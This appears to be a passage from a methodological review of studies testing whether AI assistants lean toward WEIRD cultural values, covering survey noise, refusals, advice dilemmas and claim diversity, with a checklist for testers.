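The denominator causes a bigger problem. When models agree, σ_culture is small, so the ratio is large even if each model is steady. Suppose all twelve models answer close to 9 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between them, and each has combined noise of 0.5 (invented figures). Every model then scores 2.5 and fails badly. Yet all twelve are far from a country whose people average 3, and noise of that size would not close the gap. We would expect this pattern if the models shared a strong bias. A high ratio is a good reason not to call one model more tolerant than another, but it doesn't refute the claim that they all lean the same way.

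The ratio can also make an unsteady model look reliable. On the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one for 25 of the 29 other wordings. It still passed, with a ratio of 0.57, because the models disagreed so much about homosexuality that Claude's own variation was small by comparison.

For a claim about WEIRD defaults, it is natural to measure a model's shifts against the spread between *countries*. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests whether a change of format moves a model's answers by more than the standard deviation across 15 countries, which was 0.114 with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

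Survey averages also contain noise, which makes countries look more different than they are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) corrects for this by splitting the respondents into two halves and calculating each society's average in each half. Real differences between societies appear in both halves, while sampling errors mostly don't, so the square root of the covariance between the halves gives the spread without those errors. In the paper's data, about a fifth of the apparent variance between societies was sampling noise. Nobody seems to have recalculated Nguyen and Ahmad's ratios with a denominator corrected in this way, though the data would allow it.

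The ratio also applies to asking a question once, whereas the published coordinates are averages over ten descriptions of the respondent. If those ten were independent draws from all reasonable descriptions, a σ_prompt of 0.9 would give the average an uncertainty of only about 0.9/√10, or 0.28. But averaging doesn't help when a change of wording pushes every answer in the same direction.

### Tone and refusals

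On average, both the friendly and the combative versions of Nguyen and Ahmad's instruction moved the models towards the self-expressive and secular corner of the map. The friendly version adds phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative one tells the model to answer directly and decisively. The combative tone raised the models by an average of 0.51 units on the vertical axis. Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.41 map units when the tone changed, but Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

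A shift of 2.41 units is about as large as the distance between some countries, so one prompt isn't enough to call Mistral-7B Dutch or Australian. The shift is less of a problem for the broader finding. Even if it were entirely to the left, Mistral-7B would move from 3.66 to 1.25, which is still to the right of the point for average answers, at 0.38. Gemma2-2B, at 0.88, is only 0.50 units to the right of that point, so a much smaller shift could move it past.

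Refusals cause a different kind of error because the missing answers aren't a random sample. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions of the prompt, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained further on Arabic text, refused the one on national pride. These are among the questions on which countries differ most. Without an answer on national pride, the test can't place AceGPT-7B, the only model in it designed for Arabic speakers. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the missing answer as an illustration, the model landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They don't endorse the result, and a tester shouldn't treat a filled-in answer as data.

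Rewording a question to get around a refusal can also make the reading less reliable. In an earlier run, the researchers asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B had refused to answer the survey's original wording. The median NSR on that question was 1.45 with the new wording and 0.95 when they returned to the original.

Newer models also refuse some questions. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten recent models, 20 times each. Refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for a large Mistral model to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and they dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Comparing models only on questions they all answer is fairer, but it probably excludes some of the most divisive ones.

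### Formats, dimensions and impersonation

Khan and colleagues tested three assumptions behind survey studies of this kind, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and large models from Meta and Mistral. The first was stability, the assumption that equivalent formats of a question produce equivalent answers. They took 180 opinion questions, reversed the order of the options, and asked for either a number or the full text of the option. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the difference between countries, which is 0.114.

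They also had the models judge pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect size of 0.770 for long-term versus short-term orientation, but only 0.015 for attitudes to hierarchy. So the instability is real, but its size depends on the value being tested. Asking for reasons is also not a trivial change, since people too may judge differently when they have to explain themselves.

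The second assumption, extrapolation, was that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on the rest. The models answered a questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries, and Khan and colleagues grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. When they repeated the grouping with only one or two dimensions, it matched the full grouping hardly better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem applies to any short measure of culture, not just to tests of language models. Adding dimensions improved the match, but this was inevitable because the full grouping is built from the same six. A model near Sweden on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which has only two axes, may therefore be far from Sweden on other matters.

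The last was steerability, the idea that a model can take on a named country's views when told to. With a plain instruction, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With an automatically optimised prompt, the ratio fell to 1.94. Some of the gap may come from comparing a single respondent with national averages. The result also concerns impersonation, and a model that imitates a Nigerian respondent poorly can still have stable default views.

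Khan and colleagues write that the assumptions behind survey tests fail in general but may hold in particular circumstances, and they recommend that researchers register their methods before seeing the results.

### Variation within a country

A model can match a country's average while getting the disagreement among its people wrong. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) looked for this using cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for testing whether a group shares a set of answers when the correct answers are unknown.

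The method starts by correlating every respondent's answers with every other respondent's. It then looks for a single factor behind the correlations. If one factor explains most of the agreement, the group has something like a common view. Respondents who agree more with the others get a higher "competence" score, and the group's consensus answers are averages weighted by competence. (In this method, competence means closeness to the consensus, not being right.)

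Pothugunta and Lalor ran this analysis on World Values Survey answers from ten countries, and separately on 60 sets of model answers per country, from ten models with six prompts each. They counted how many consensus answers matched and compared how strongly people and models agreed among themselves. On corruption, the models reached the same consensus as people on at least 80% of questions but agreed more than people did. On science and technology, the models also agreed more than people did, but they settled on the human answer for fewer than half of the questions. On happiness, the models agreed much less than people did in the five countries with less ethnic diversity.

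Repeated answers from the same model could by themselves inflate the agreement among models. The prompts also named the country, so the study doesn't directly measure defaults. A tester could adapt the method by leaving the country out of the prompts and checking how close the default answers are to each country's consensus.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, examined how answers to different survey questions are related. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Of the four small models he tested, a Mistral model came closest to the average American answers, but its answers were not related to each other in the way the human answers were. On his measure of this difference, the model was 1.62 from the human data, while national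 populations were 0.64 to 0.95 from each other.

Wightman and colleagues tested how much a person's country matters by scoring each of 50,116 respondents on closeness to each model. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in those scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 personal characteristics such as education, income and religion raised this to between 28% and 43%. Country therefore doesn't explain most of the variation in how close Europeans are to a model, so even a reliable "nearest country" leaves out a lot.

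### What forced choices miss

Most survey tests require the model to pick an option. This makes scoring easy, but it rules out answers the model might otherwise give, such as "it depends" and "neither".

Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and all 11 countries came out equal. The ranking may still matter, because a model that has to rank applicants for a job can't answer "no preference". But a forced choice shows which way a model leans when it has to choose, and a user who asks an open question may never see that lean.

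Free-text answers seem to be more balanced, at least sometimes. Didenko and colleagues report that five of the six free-text answers from GPT-4 examined for an earlier benchmark, CDEval, favoured neither side of its two-option scenarios. Six answers is very few, and other studies disagree about the direction of the effect. One found that models' multiple-choice answers look close to random after correcting for the order of the options, and another found that cultural leanings get stronger without fixed options.

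In *STONIC* (2026), Didenko and colleagues gave models the same situations in several formats and kept the results for each format separate. They warn that a value a model endorses in ratings and choices may not appear in its free answers. Within a model, the median rank correlation between questionnaire answers and free-text completions was 0.04, which is practically none. If this holds for the leading assistants, we can infer very little about the advice they give from their position on the map.

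When a model reasons before it answers, its measured position can depend heavily on how the tester samples its output. Libovický measured the average squared difference between model and human answers. By the same measure, the national populations he compared were 0.009 to 0.069 apart. With reasoning and random sampling, the Mistral model was 0.022 from the United States, about as close as one Western country is to another. When it reasoned but always picked the most probable word, it was 0.188 away, farther than Germany is from Iran. The models he tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less.

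Concrete situations may give more reliable results than abstract questions. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording a values questionnaire changed models' scores by 9.3% of the average score, while rewording everyday scenarios that called for a decision changed them by 2.5%.

### A second instrument

Repeating one test more carefully cannot show that it measures the right thing. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) takes its approach from economists who ask people what they would pay for things with no market price, and so can't look up the correct answer. These economists check whether different measures of the same thing agree (convergent validity) and whether the answers match some measure closer to the truth (criterion validity). For an assistant, the closer measure would be its behavior in real conversations.

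*GYROval* also measures roughly the same two axes as the map. It tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale depending on the topic, role or language, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. This suggests that comparisons between models are more dependable with 224 scenarios than with ten questions.

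However, the options always appeared in the same order, and the option that raises the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option would get a high score every time, and its rank would be stable. An early pilot found no substantial order effect, but its details are lost. No people have taken the test, so it can rank models but can't show that any of them is WEIRD.

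Wightman and colleagues' European survey does have human answers, and models are less likely to have memorised it than the much-reused World Values Survey. The ten models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, were on average closest to people in Sweden and farthest from people in Bulgaria, and closer to richer, better educated and less religious respondents. This agreement with the map studies is the best evidence so far that the lean isn't an artefact of ten particular questions. But the survey covers only 29 European countries and Israel, so it doesn't show how far the models are from Indonesians or Nigerians. Moderate answers also raise the closeness score. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored highest, often chose the middle of the scale, so comparing countries for one model is safer than comparing models.

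On criterion validity, Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which models' stated values correlated at below 0.3 with their choices in a donation task.

### A checklist for testers and readers

The conclusion from each check below assumes that the earlier checks went well. A limited budget is better spent on rewording prompts than on rerunning them. Didenko and colleagues cite one analysis in which going from 1 to 20 reruns raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. However, Libovický recommends dozens of samples when comparing the full spread of a model's answers with a population's.

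| Check | What to do and report | Strongest conclusion if the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | Send each prompt at least ten times at the temperature users get, and report the spread | This version of the model tends to give this answer to this exact prompt |
| Rewordings | Vary the question, the tone, the order of options and the answer format, and report the range of positions as well as the average | The model leans this way on these questions in the language tested |
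| Languages | Use the survey's official translations where they exist, and give a separate position for each language | The lean is not limited to one language, or the model has a different default in each |
| Refusals | Report them by model and question, fill in nothing, and compare models on the questions they all answered | The lean holds for the questions the model is willing to answer |
| Human yardstick | Compare the noise with the spread between countries, and give distances as well as the nearest country | The answers are closer to one group of countries than to another |
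| Second instrument | Use a different survey with human answers, and put the same topics to the model as open requests for advice | The lean is not peculiar to one questionnaire, and if the advice agrees, it reaches users |

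## Testing how assistants reason, define concepts and give advice

A value survey can show that an assistant rates family as very important, but not whether the assistant takes "family" to mean a couple with children or several dozen relatives with claims on each other's money. Repeating the question won't show which of these the assistant would assume when someone asks for advice.

*Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a difference between values and ontologies, where an ontology is a set of assumptions about what exists and where one thing stops and another begins. An analysis of a therapy app's values might find that the app ignores certain groups of patients, while an analysis of its ontology might find that it has no place for healing that a whole community does together. Asking the app to agree or disagree with statements would probably not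 reveal that omission.

Asking a chatbot directly about its assumptions doesn't help much either. When Haghighi and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot about the ontology behind its beliefs, it replied, "As an AI language model, I don't exist in any ontology." Testers therefore have to infer a model's assumptions from how it handles other tasks.

### Sorting things and describing people

In the triad task, which comes from cultural psychology, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and say which two belong together. They can pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, or shampoo with hair because people use shampoo on hair. WEIRD people are much more likely than others to choose by category, which psychologists take as a sign of analytic reasoning.

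In 2023, Atari and colleagues gave 20 triads to OpenAI's GPT, querying it 1,100 times, and compared its answers with those of 31 human populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The triads add to the survey evidence because they aren't political. Training a model to sound tolerant might change its answer to a survey question about homosexuality, but it is hard to see why that training would change its answer to a triad about shampoo.

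The human data in this comparison are less reliable. All but one of the populations took the test on a website, yourmorals.org, whose users may be more educated than their compatriots. The exception was the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of South America, whom researchers interviewed with a similar version. National averages also hide differences within countries. Atari and colleagues cite earlier work which found that liberals think more analytically than conservatives, and that thinking styles in China differ between regions that traditionally grew rice and those that grew wheat. GPT could therefore resemble educated liberals in many places rather than the Dutch in particular.

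Their other experiment adapted the "I am" task, in which WEIRD people tend to list traits more than roles and relationships. The researchers asked GPT, again 1,100 times, for ten ways "an average person" might identify themselves, and it mostly gave personal characteristics. Since most people aren't WEIRD, GPT seems to be wrong about the average person. But the prompt was about other people, so the result doesn't show how GPT would describe itself or treat a user. The coding is also debatable. Atari and colleagues class "I am a football player" as a personal characteristic, although being on a team could equally count as a social role.

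Neither result can be assumed to hold for a current OpenAI assistant, let alone for Claude or Gemini. Repeating the experiments would be cheap, and testers should run them in several languages, because a model that sorts by category in English may not do so in Chinese.

### Defining a human and drawing a tree

Haghighi and colleagues wrote 14 questions and asked each one once to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard, the Google chatbot that became Gemini. They asked for definitions in some questions, and in others they asked the chatbots to identify the limits of their own answers. GPT-4 and Bard answered "What is a human?" with several definitions, including biological and cultural ones, but every definition started from the human as a separate biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western views.

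The researchers also asked what ontology a person would form after memorizing all the text the chatbot was trained on. They hoped this would get around canned refusals to discuss bias. The chatbots listed mostly Western schools, each by name, such as individualist, humanist and rationalist thought. They tended to put non-Western thought in broad groups such as "Indigenous ontologies" and "African ontologies". But GPT-4 and Bard both mentioned Asase Yaa, or Mother Earth, from Akan cosmology.

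The uneven lists are better evidence than the definitions because the contrast appears within a chatbot's own answers and doesn't depend on a human baseline. But "ontology" is a term from Western philosophy, so the question may have steered the chatbots toward Western schools. The definitions are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't ask any people the same question, and a biology teacher in Jakarta might also start from the biological individual.

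They say that the exercise is not a systematic audit. But *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), a news article from Stanford HAI, which Landay co-directs, calls it a "systematic analysis" and concludes that current architectures have no way to surface other perspectives. Bard did offer one when asked, so the finding covers only what these early chatbots said by default.

The tree in the paper's subtitle comes from a separate set of image prompts to GPT-4o. According to Stanford HAI, Haghighi asked for a picture of a tree and got a lone trunk with spreading branches, though she had imagined one with roots. When she added that she was from Iran, the picture gained a desert and stereotypical Iranian patterns, but still no roots. They appeared only when she wrote that everything in the world is connected. The example illustrates well how cultural style differs from an underlying assumption about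 what a tree includes, but it isn't evidence of a WEIRD default, because many Iranians might also draw a tree without roots.

Assumptions can also enter through software built around a model, and a tester may have to read the code to find them. Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, a simulation in which a language model runs 25 characters. The program selects a character's memories by relevance, recency and importance, and the model assigns the importance scores. In the developers' example, eating breakfast alone in one's room gets a low score and a breakup gets a high one. The program scores only waking events, so it would leave out part of what people remember in cultures that treat dreams as important experiences.

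### The same question in English and Indonesian

Barkin, whose friend received the advice about his family, examined whether such assumptions change with the language of the question. His employer, the University of Puget Sound, gives the title of his paper as *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI*. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in both languages about education, responsibility and well-being, and about Indonesian terms that are hard to translate, such as *gotong royong*, a tradition of communal mutual help.

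Barkin reports in The Jakarta Post that, in both languages, the answers about education dealt with individual development, personal autonomy, critical thinking and preparation for work. They mostly left out ethical discipline, which he says Indonesian education has long emphasized. When a question merely used *malu*, the Indonesian word for shared social awareness, one typical answer treated it as a normal emotion to manage through self-reflection and building confidence.

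The university's summary says that AI misread *malu* as personal embarrassment, but omits that the models described the word's social meaning when Barkin asked for a definition.

Barkin's method is interpretive: he draws on more than 30 years of studying Indonesia to judge what an answer leaves out, which a coder without that background could easily miss. But the newspaper article gives no counts, prompts or model versions, so readers can't tell how often the pattern occurred or check it themselves. He also compares the answers with scholarship on Indonesian traditions rather than with answers from Indonesian parents, who might talk about jobs first too. He attributes the pattern partly to models reasoning internally in English, which a comparison of finished answers can't show.

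### Advice on ten dilemmas

The largest of the advice tests is Jeripity Venkata's *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026). It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?" In one, the user's family is pressing them to marry a suitable person they feel nothing for. In another, the eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home.

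The prompts covered ten countries. For the United States, each dilemma had one version, in English with no country named. For each of the other nine countries, it had three: one in the local language, one in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. With 28 versions of each of the ten dilemmas, the three models gave 840 answers in total. The number of languages in the abstract is seven, but the list of translations has eight besides English.

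Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores. From this average he subtracted an "anchor", the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale. A positive gap between the two is meant to show that the advice is more individualist than the country's people. The average gap was 0.76 overall, 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

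The figures below average his published scores and anchors for each country. Small discrepancies in the gaps come from rounding.

| Country | Survey anchor | Advice score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.19 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.89 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.70 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
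| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

The abstract says that the gap is largest for Nigeria and India, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. A bigger problem is that the United States has a gap of 0.65, not far below the average of 0.77 for the other nine countries. By this measure, the advice is too individualist for Americans by almost as much as it is for people in the other countries. This suggests that much of the gap comes from comparing two scales that aren't equivalent, rather than from a mismatch between Western advice and local values.

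The anchors give other reasons to think so. Jeripity Venkata says that he rescaled each survey question between the ends of its answer scale. But Japan's anchor on divorce is exactly 5 and China's on authority is exactly 1, which that method could produce only if everyone surveyed in those countries gave the same extreme answer. The rescaling probably stretched the countries' averages to fill the range from 1 to 5. If so, a score of 1 means that a country had the lowest average of those compared, not that it is strongly collectivist. The topics also match loosely, with attitudes to divorce as the anchor for the arranged marriage and religion as the anchor for seeing a therapist.

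Japan's negative gap depends on the same anchors. The advice for Japan scored 3.68, about the same as the advice for China and Mexico, so Japan stands out mainly because its anchor is so high. Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that the models encode an outdated picture of a group-minded Japan is still plausible.

The advice scores are more informative without the anchors. English with no country named is the closest thing here to a default, and its advice averaged 4.23. Also with no country named, seven of the eight other languages each averaged between 3.90 and 4.10, and only Hindi was much lower, at 3.15. The two scoring models therefore rated advice in Russian or Korean as nearly as individualist as advice in English. Naming a country had more effect than changing the language. In English, it lowered the average to 3.71, although the score for Germany rose to 4.40.

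Writing the prompts in the local language as well as naming the country made Claude's answers 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. These shifts are small, and the prompts were translated with Google Translate, so a slightly different translation might reverse them.

Two models scored the answers. Their scores correlated at only .58, and no person checked them. Each model received the answer and the name of the country but not the dilemma. The country's name could have influenced the scores, but there is some evidence that it had little effect. A third of the Nigerian prompts were identical to the English prompts used for the United States and named no country. Answers to these prompts scored 4.17 when the user was labeled Nigerian and 4.23 when the user was labeled American.

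The dilemmas themselves may encourage individualist advice. Jeripity Venkata describes them as symmetric, but in one, a user who has had anxiety for a year says "I genuinely need help", while the family says such problems aren't real. Advising that user to see a therapist would probably count as individualist, but a devoted uncle in Lagos might give the same advice. A fairer set would include dilemmas in which the user wants to follow the family and an outsider recommends independence.

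The results also differ by topic. The gap was largest for a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career (+1.85) and for the arranged marriage (about +1.8). It was slightly negative (−0.26) for an employee who thinks the manager is wrong, where the models tended to advise caution. These differences are only suggestive because each situation had one dilemma, but the models don't seem to apply a single rule everywhere.

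### How varied the claims are

An assistant can also narrow what people know by leaving things out. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measured how many different claims models make about a topic. They took 200 request templates from real ChatGPT conversations and inserted 155 topics, including the Berlin Wall, free speech and well-known figures from 12 countries. They then gave the resulting prompts to 27 models.

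Another model split the answers into about 70 million single claims. The researchers then grouped two claims together only if each implied the other. This keeps "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" apart from its denial, which a comparison of wording would treat as nearly the same. The diversity score for a model on a topic is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. The score behaves like a count of equally common claims. Suppose 100 claims about the Berlin Wall fall into four groups (invented figures). With 25 claims in each group, D is 4. With 97 in one group and one in each of the others, D is about 1.2, because a reader would nearly always meet the same claim.

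GPT-5 was the most diverse model, with a score of 2,621. The first 40 Google results for the topic's name scored 3,110, so GPT-5 was about 16% less diverse than the search. (The paper gives 18.6%, which is how much higher the search scored than GPT-5.) The true difference is probably larger, because 40 pages can't capture everything a search could return. Most model families became more diverse between 2023 and 2025. Giving a model retrieved web pages raised the average score from about 940 to 1,600. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones.

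Wright and colleagues treat low diversity as a risk to collective knowledge. But a false claim raises the diversity score as much as a true one, so some of the web's higher score could come from errors that GPT-5 leaves out. Diverse claims can also share an assumption. A thousand different facts about a country's schools might all depend on the idea that education exists to prepare individuals for work.

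The comparison with Wikipedia has more to do with culture. For topics tied to particular countries, the researchers kept only the models' claims that also appeared in Wikipedia, then compared those found in the English edition with those found in the local-language edition. The English matches were significantly more diverse for five of the eight countries, and the local-language matches were not significantly more diverse for any. This fits the complaint that models repeat what English speakers have written about a place. Asking the models in the local languages might narrow the difference.

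### Which country's rules a chatbot assumes

Some unstated premises are easier to check, such as which country an answer assumes. If a user asks about unemployment insurance without naming a country, the answer may describe one country's system. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested this with 60 short prompts such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression". They put each prompt, in English and in Chinese, to four American and three Chinese models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek. They also varied the system prompt, which gave 2,520 answers.

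A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer assumed, without knowing which model had written it. A second person coded 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83%. The table gives percentages for answers produced without an added system prompt and leaves out the few that assumed some other country.

| Models and language | US rules | Chinese rules | Several countries | No particular country |
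|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, asked in English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| American, asked in Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| Chinese, asked in English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| Chinese, asked in Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 18.9 | 17.8 |

The language of the question affected which country's rules the models assumed much more than whether the model was American or Chinese. American models almost never assumed American rules when the question was in Chinese, which gives little support to the idea that assistants carry American assumptions into every language. When the system prompt required a single answer, the Chinese models assumed American rules for 81% of the English questions, compared with 70% for the American models.

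Critics of WEIRD defaults might welcome this sensitivity to language, since Barkin complains that a question in Indonesian drew American advice. Wang and Suresh see it as a risk, because someone in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese may get another country's rules. They recommend that the assistant ask where the user lives, or say at the start which country its answer covers. A user's language is a poor indication of which law applies, and it may be only slightly better for predicting how a family makes decisions.

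The audit covered two languages, and its prompts were bare noun phrases, which people may type into a search box but less often give to an assistant. A wider test could use *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, which has 2,156 questions in 12 languages about laws, dates, measurements and other facts that depend on a place the question doesn't name.

### Whether this amounts to one epistemology

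In Chinese, American models almost completely stopped assuming American institutions, including the legal system. The assumed kind of person mostly stayed the same, and the advice in Jeripity Venkata's audit was nearly as individualist as in English (3.95 against 4.23). Barkin writes of a Western worldview that persists from one language to another, but if assistants had a single outlook of that kind, most of their assumptions would be expected to stay the same when the language changed.

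Nobody has run all these tests on the same models. The triads were tested on a GPT model from 2023, the definitions on four early chatbots, and the dilemmas on models from 2025 and 2026. So it is unknown whether a model that groups hair with beard is also more likely to tell an eldest child to take the job abroad. The two habits are supposed to go together in people, but a model could easily have one without the other.

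These tests hardly examine what assistants count as evidence, which is also part of epistemology. The closest test is a dilemma in which a user who has read extensively about an illness disagrees with a doctor. The scoring models rated the advice on individualism, autonomy, deference to authority and family orientation, but not on what it accepted as evidence. A proper test would vary the source of a claim (a clinical trial, an elder, a religious text, the user's own experience) and record how much weight the assistant gives the claim.

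The evidence suggests that several assistants tend to start from the individual when they define a person or advise on private life. This pattern is narrower than a shared epistemology, and human coders still need to confirm it.

### Designing a better test

A good test can start from a question that different communities answer in well-documented ways. Education is a convenient example because Barkin's work suggests what to look for. The tester could ask both "What is education for?" and "What should I look for in a school for my daughter?" The second is closer to what users ask, and the results for *malu* suggest that a model may mention a tradition in a definition but leave it out of its advice.

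Before collecting answers, the tester writes a codebook from ethnographies and interviews. It might list purposes of education such as preparation for work, individual development, moral discipline, religious learning and service to the community, with a rule and an example for each. It also needs a code for answers that ask about the family's priorities. Coders record whether each answer omits a purpose, mentions it or bases its recommendation on it. Otherwise, a long answer that mentions every purpose but recommends the school with the best exam results would look balanced.

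Translation needs particular care. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that answers in two languages may disagree purely because the words for a concept differ in meaning. If *pendidikan* covers moral upbringing more fully than "education" does, different answers may both be correct. Bilingual informants can say what each word covers before anyone codes a difference as bias.

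The tester should then ask each assistant every question repeatedly, in several wordings and languages, without naming a country. At least two people who know the relevant community should code the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the tester should report how often the coders agree. A language model can help code large numbers of answers once its codes match theirs on a sample.

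The informants answer the same questions in their own words, without seeing the codebook. They should differ in age, schooling, religion and region, and some should come from the United States, because Jeripity Venkata's audit shows that a gap can be misleading without that comparison. In an invented example, 40% of parents in one Indonesian city put moral discipline first, 30% individual development, 20% work and 10% service, while an assistant puts individual development first in 90% of its answers and work first in 10%. Wright and colleagues' formula gives the parents a diversity of about 3.6 and the assistant about 1.4. The tester should also compare two random halves of the parents to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

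Finally, a separate group of informants should read the assistants' answers and say whether they would follow them. Parents who put moral discipline first may still find advice about exam results useful, perhaps because they expect to teach discipline at home. In that case, the assistant's answer suits them even though it differs from their own, and coding alone would not reveal this.

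## Comparing assistants from different companies

To tell a shared cultural default from ordinary agreement, a tester has to know how much the assistants would agree without one. Suppose a mother in Jakarta asks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini which of two schools to choose for her daughter, and all three recommend the one with the better exam results. Their answers may reflect a shared assumption about what education is for. They may also match because the other school is bad or because she mentioned university, in which case most people would recommend the same school.

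### What to compare agreement with

The null comparison is how much assistants would be expected to agree without a shared default. Researchers can estimate it from reruns of one model, human answers to the same prompt, or answers to the same prompt that differ in content.

Repeating a test on one model shows how much its answers vary. If ChatGPT's answers differ from Claude's no more than from its own earlier ones, the two assistants are interchangeable on that test. This is the most agreement two assistants can be expected to show. Two that agree less may still share a bias, because a tester can often tell two models apart even when neither gives an answer that an Indonesian parent would give.

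Comparing assistants' answers with people's can show whether the assistants' answers vary less or are skewed in one direction. A comparison with Americans alone could show that assistants vary less than Americans do, but showing that they cluster in one part of the human range would require answers from people in several countries.

A program that measures similarity will score two replies to the mother in Jakarta as fairly similar even if they recommend different schools, because they will share a topic, a language and probably a polite tone. The tester can measure such pairs and use their scores as a baseline.

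As an invented example, suppose replies that recommend different schools have a similarity of 0.70 (the floor), reruns of one model 0.85 (the ceiling), and replies from different companies' assistants 0.75. The similarity between companies is then only a third of the way from the floor to the ceiling. Reporting only the 0.75 would make the assistants seem much more alike.

### Distances on the map

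In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, GPT-4o was closer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 than to OpenAI's own GPT-4o-mini, and closer still to the Chinese model Yi-6B. The ten models with a position form 45 pairs, and the four pairs from a single company are on average 3.3 units apart, while the 41 pairs from different companies are on average 3.2 apart. Knowing who made two of these models doesn't help to predict the distance between them. (Three of the four same-company pairs are small Qwen models from Alibaba, so this may not hold for larger ones.)

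All ten models fall on the self-expressive side of the map. If each were equally likely to land on either side, the chance of all ten landing there would be 1 in 1,024. Models from the same company aren't independent, so it is safer to count each of the seven companies once, which gives 1 in 128.

A coin toss may be the wrong null comparison, though. The models all answer in fluent English, and educated English speakers probably land on the self-expressive side more often than not. If 80% of them do (an invented figure), seven chosen at random would all land there about 21% of the time. The models clearly don't resemble randomly chosen countries, but we can't tell from the map whether they are more alike than seven educated English speakers would be.

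How much the models agree depends on the question. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi3-Mini, from three companies, all consistently gave the maximum score of 10 when asked whether homosexuality can be justified. The models disagreed most on the questions about abortion and aims for the country.

### Comparing models with 15,000 people

The largest comparison with human answers is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2026). The researchers collected 60 prompts for everyday uses of a chatbot, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. For each prompt they prepared one balanced answer and two at opposite ends of a value dimension. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One answer might mention the support of the user's faith, and another might say only that healing takes time. About 70%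 of the prompts concerned the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 of the prompts in a local language, with the three prepared answers and one written by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and picked a favourite. On the vertical axis, a secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. The horizontal axis worked the same way, with self-expression scoring 1 and survival 0. A person's position on each axis was their average score, excluding the times they picked Llama's answer.

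Then 21 models each answered the same prompts 20 times. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. In English, almost all the models' positions fell in the corner that is both secular-rational and self-expressive. In every country, people clustered near the middle, but many fell in each of the four corners.

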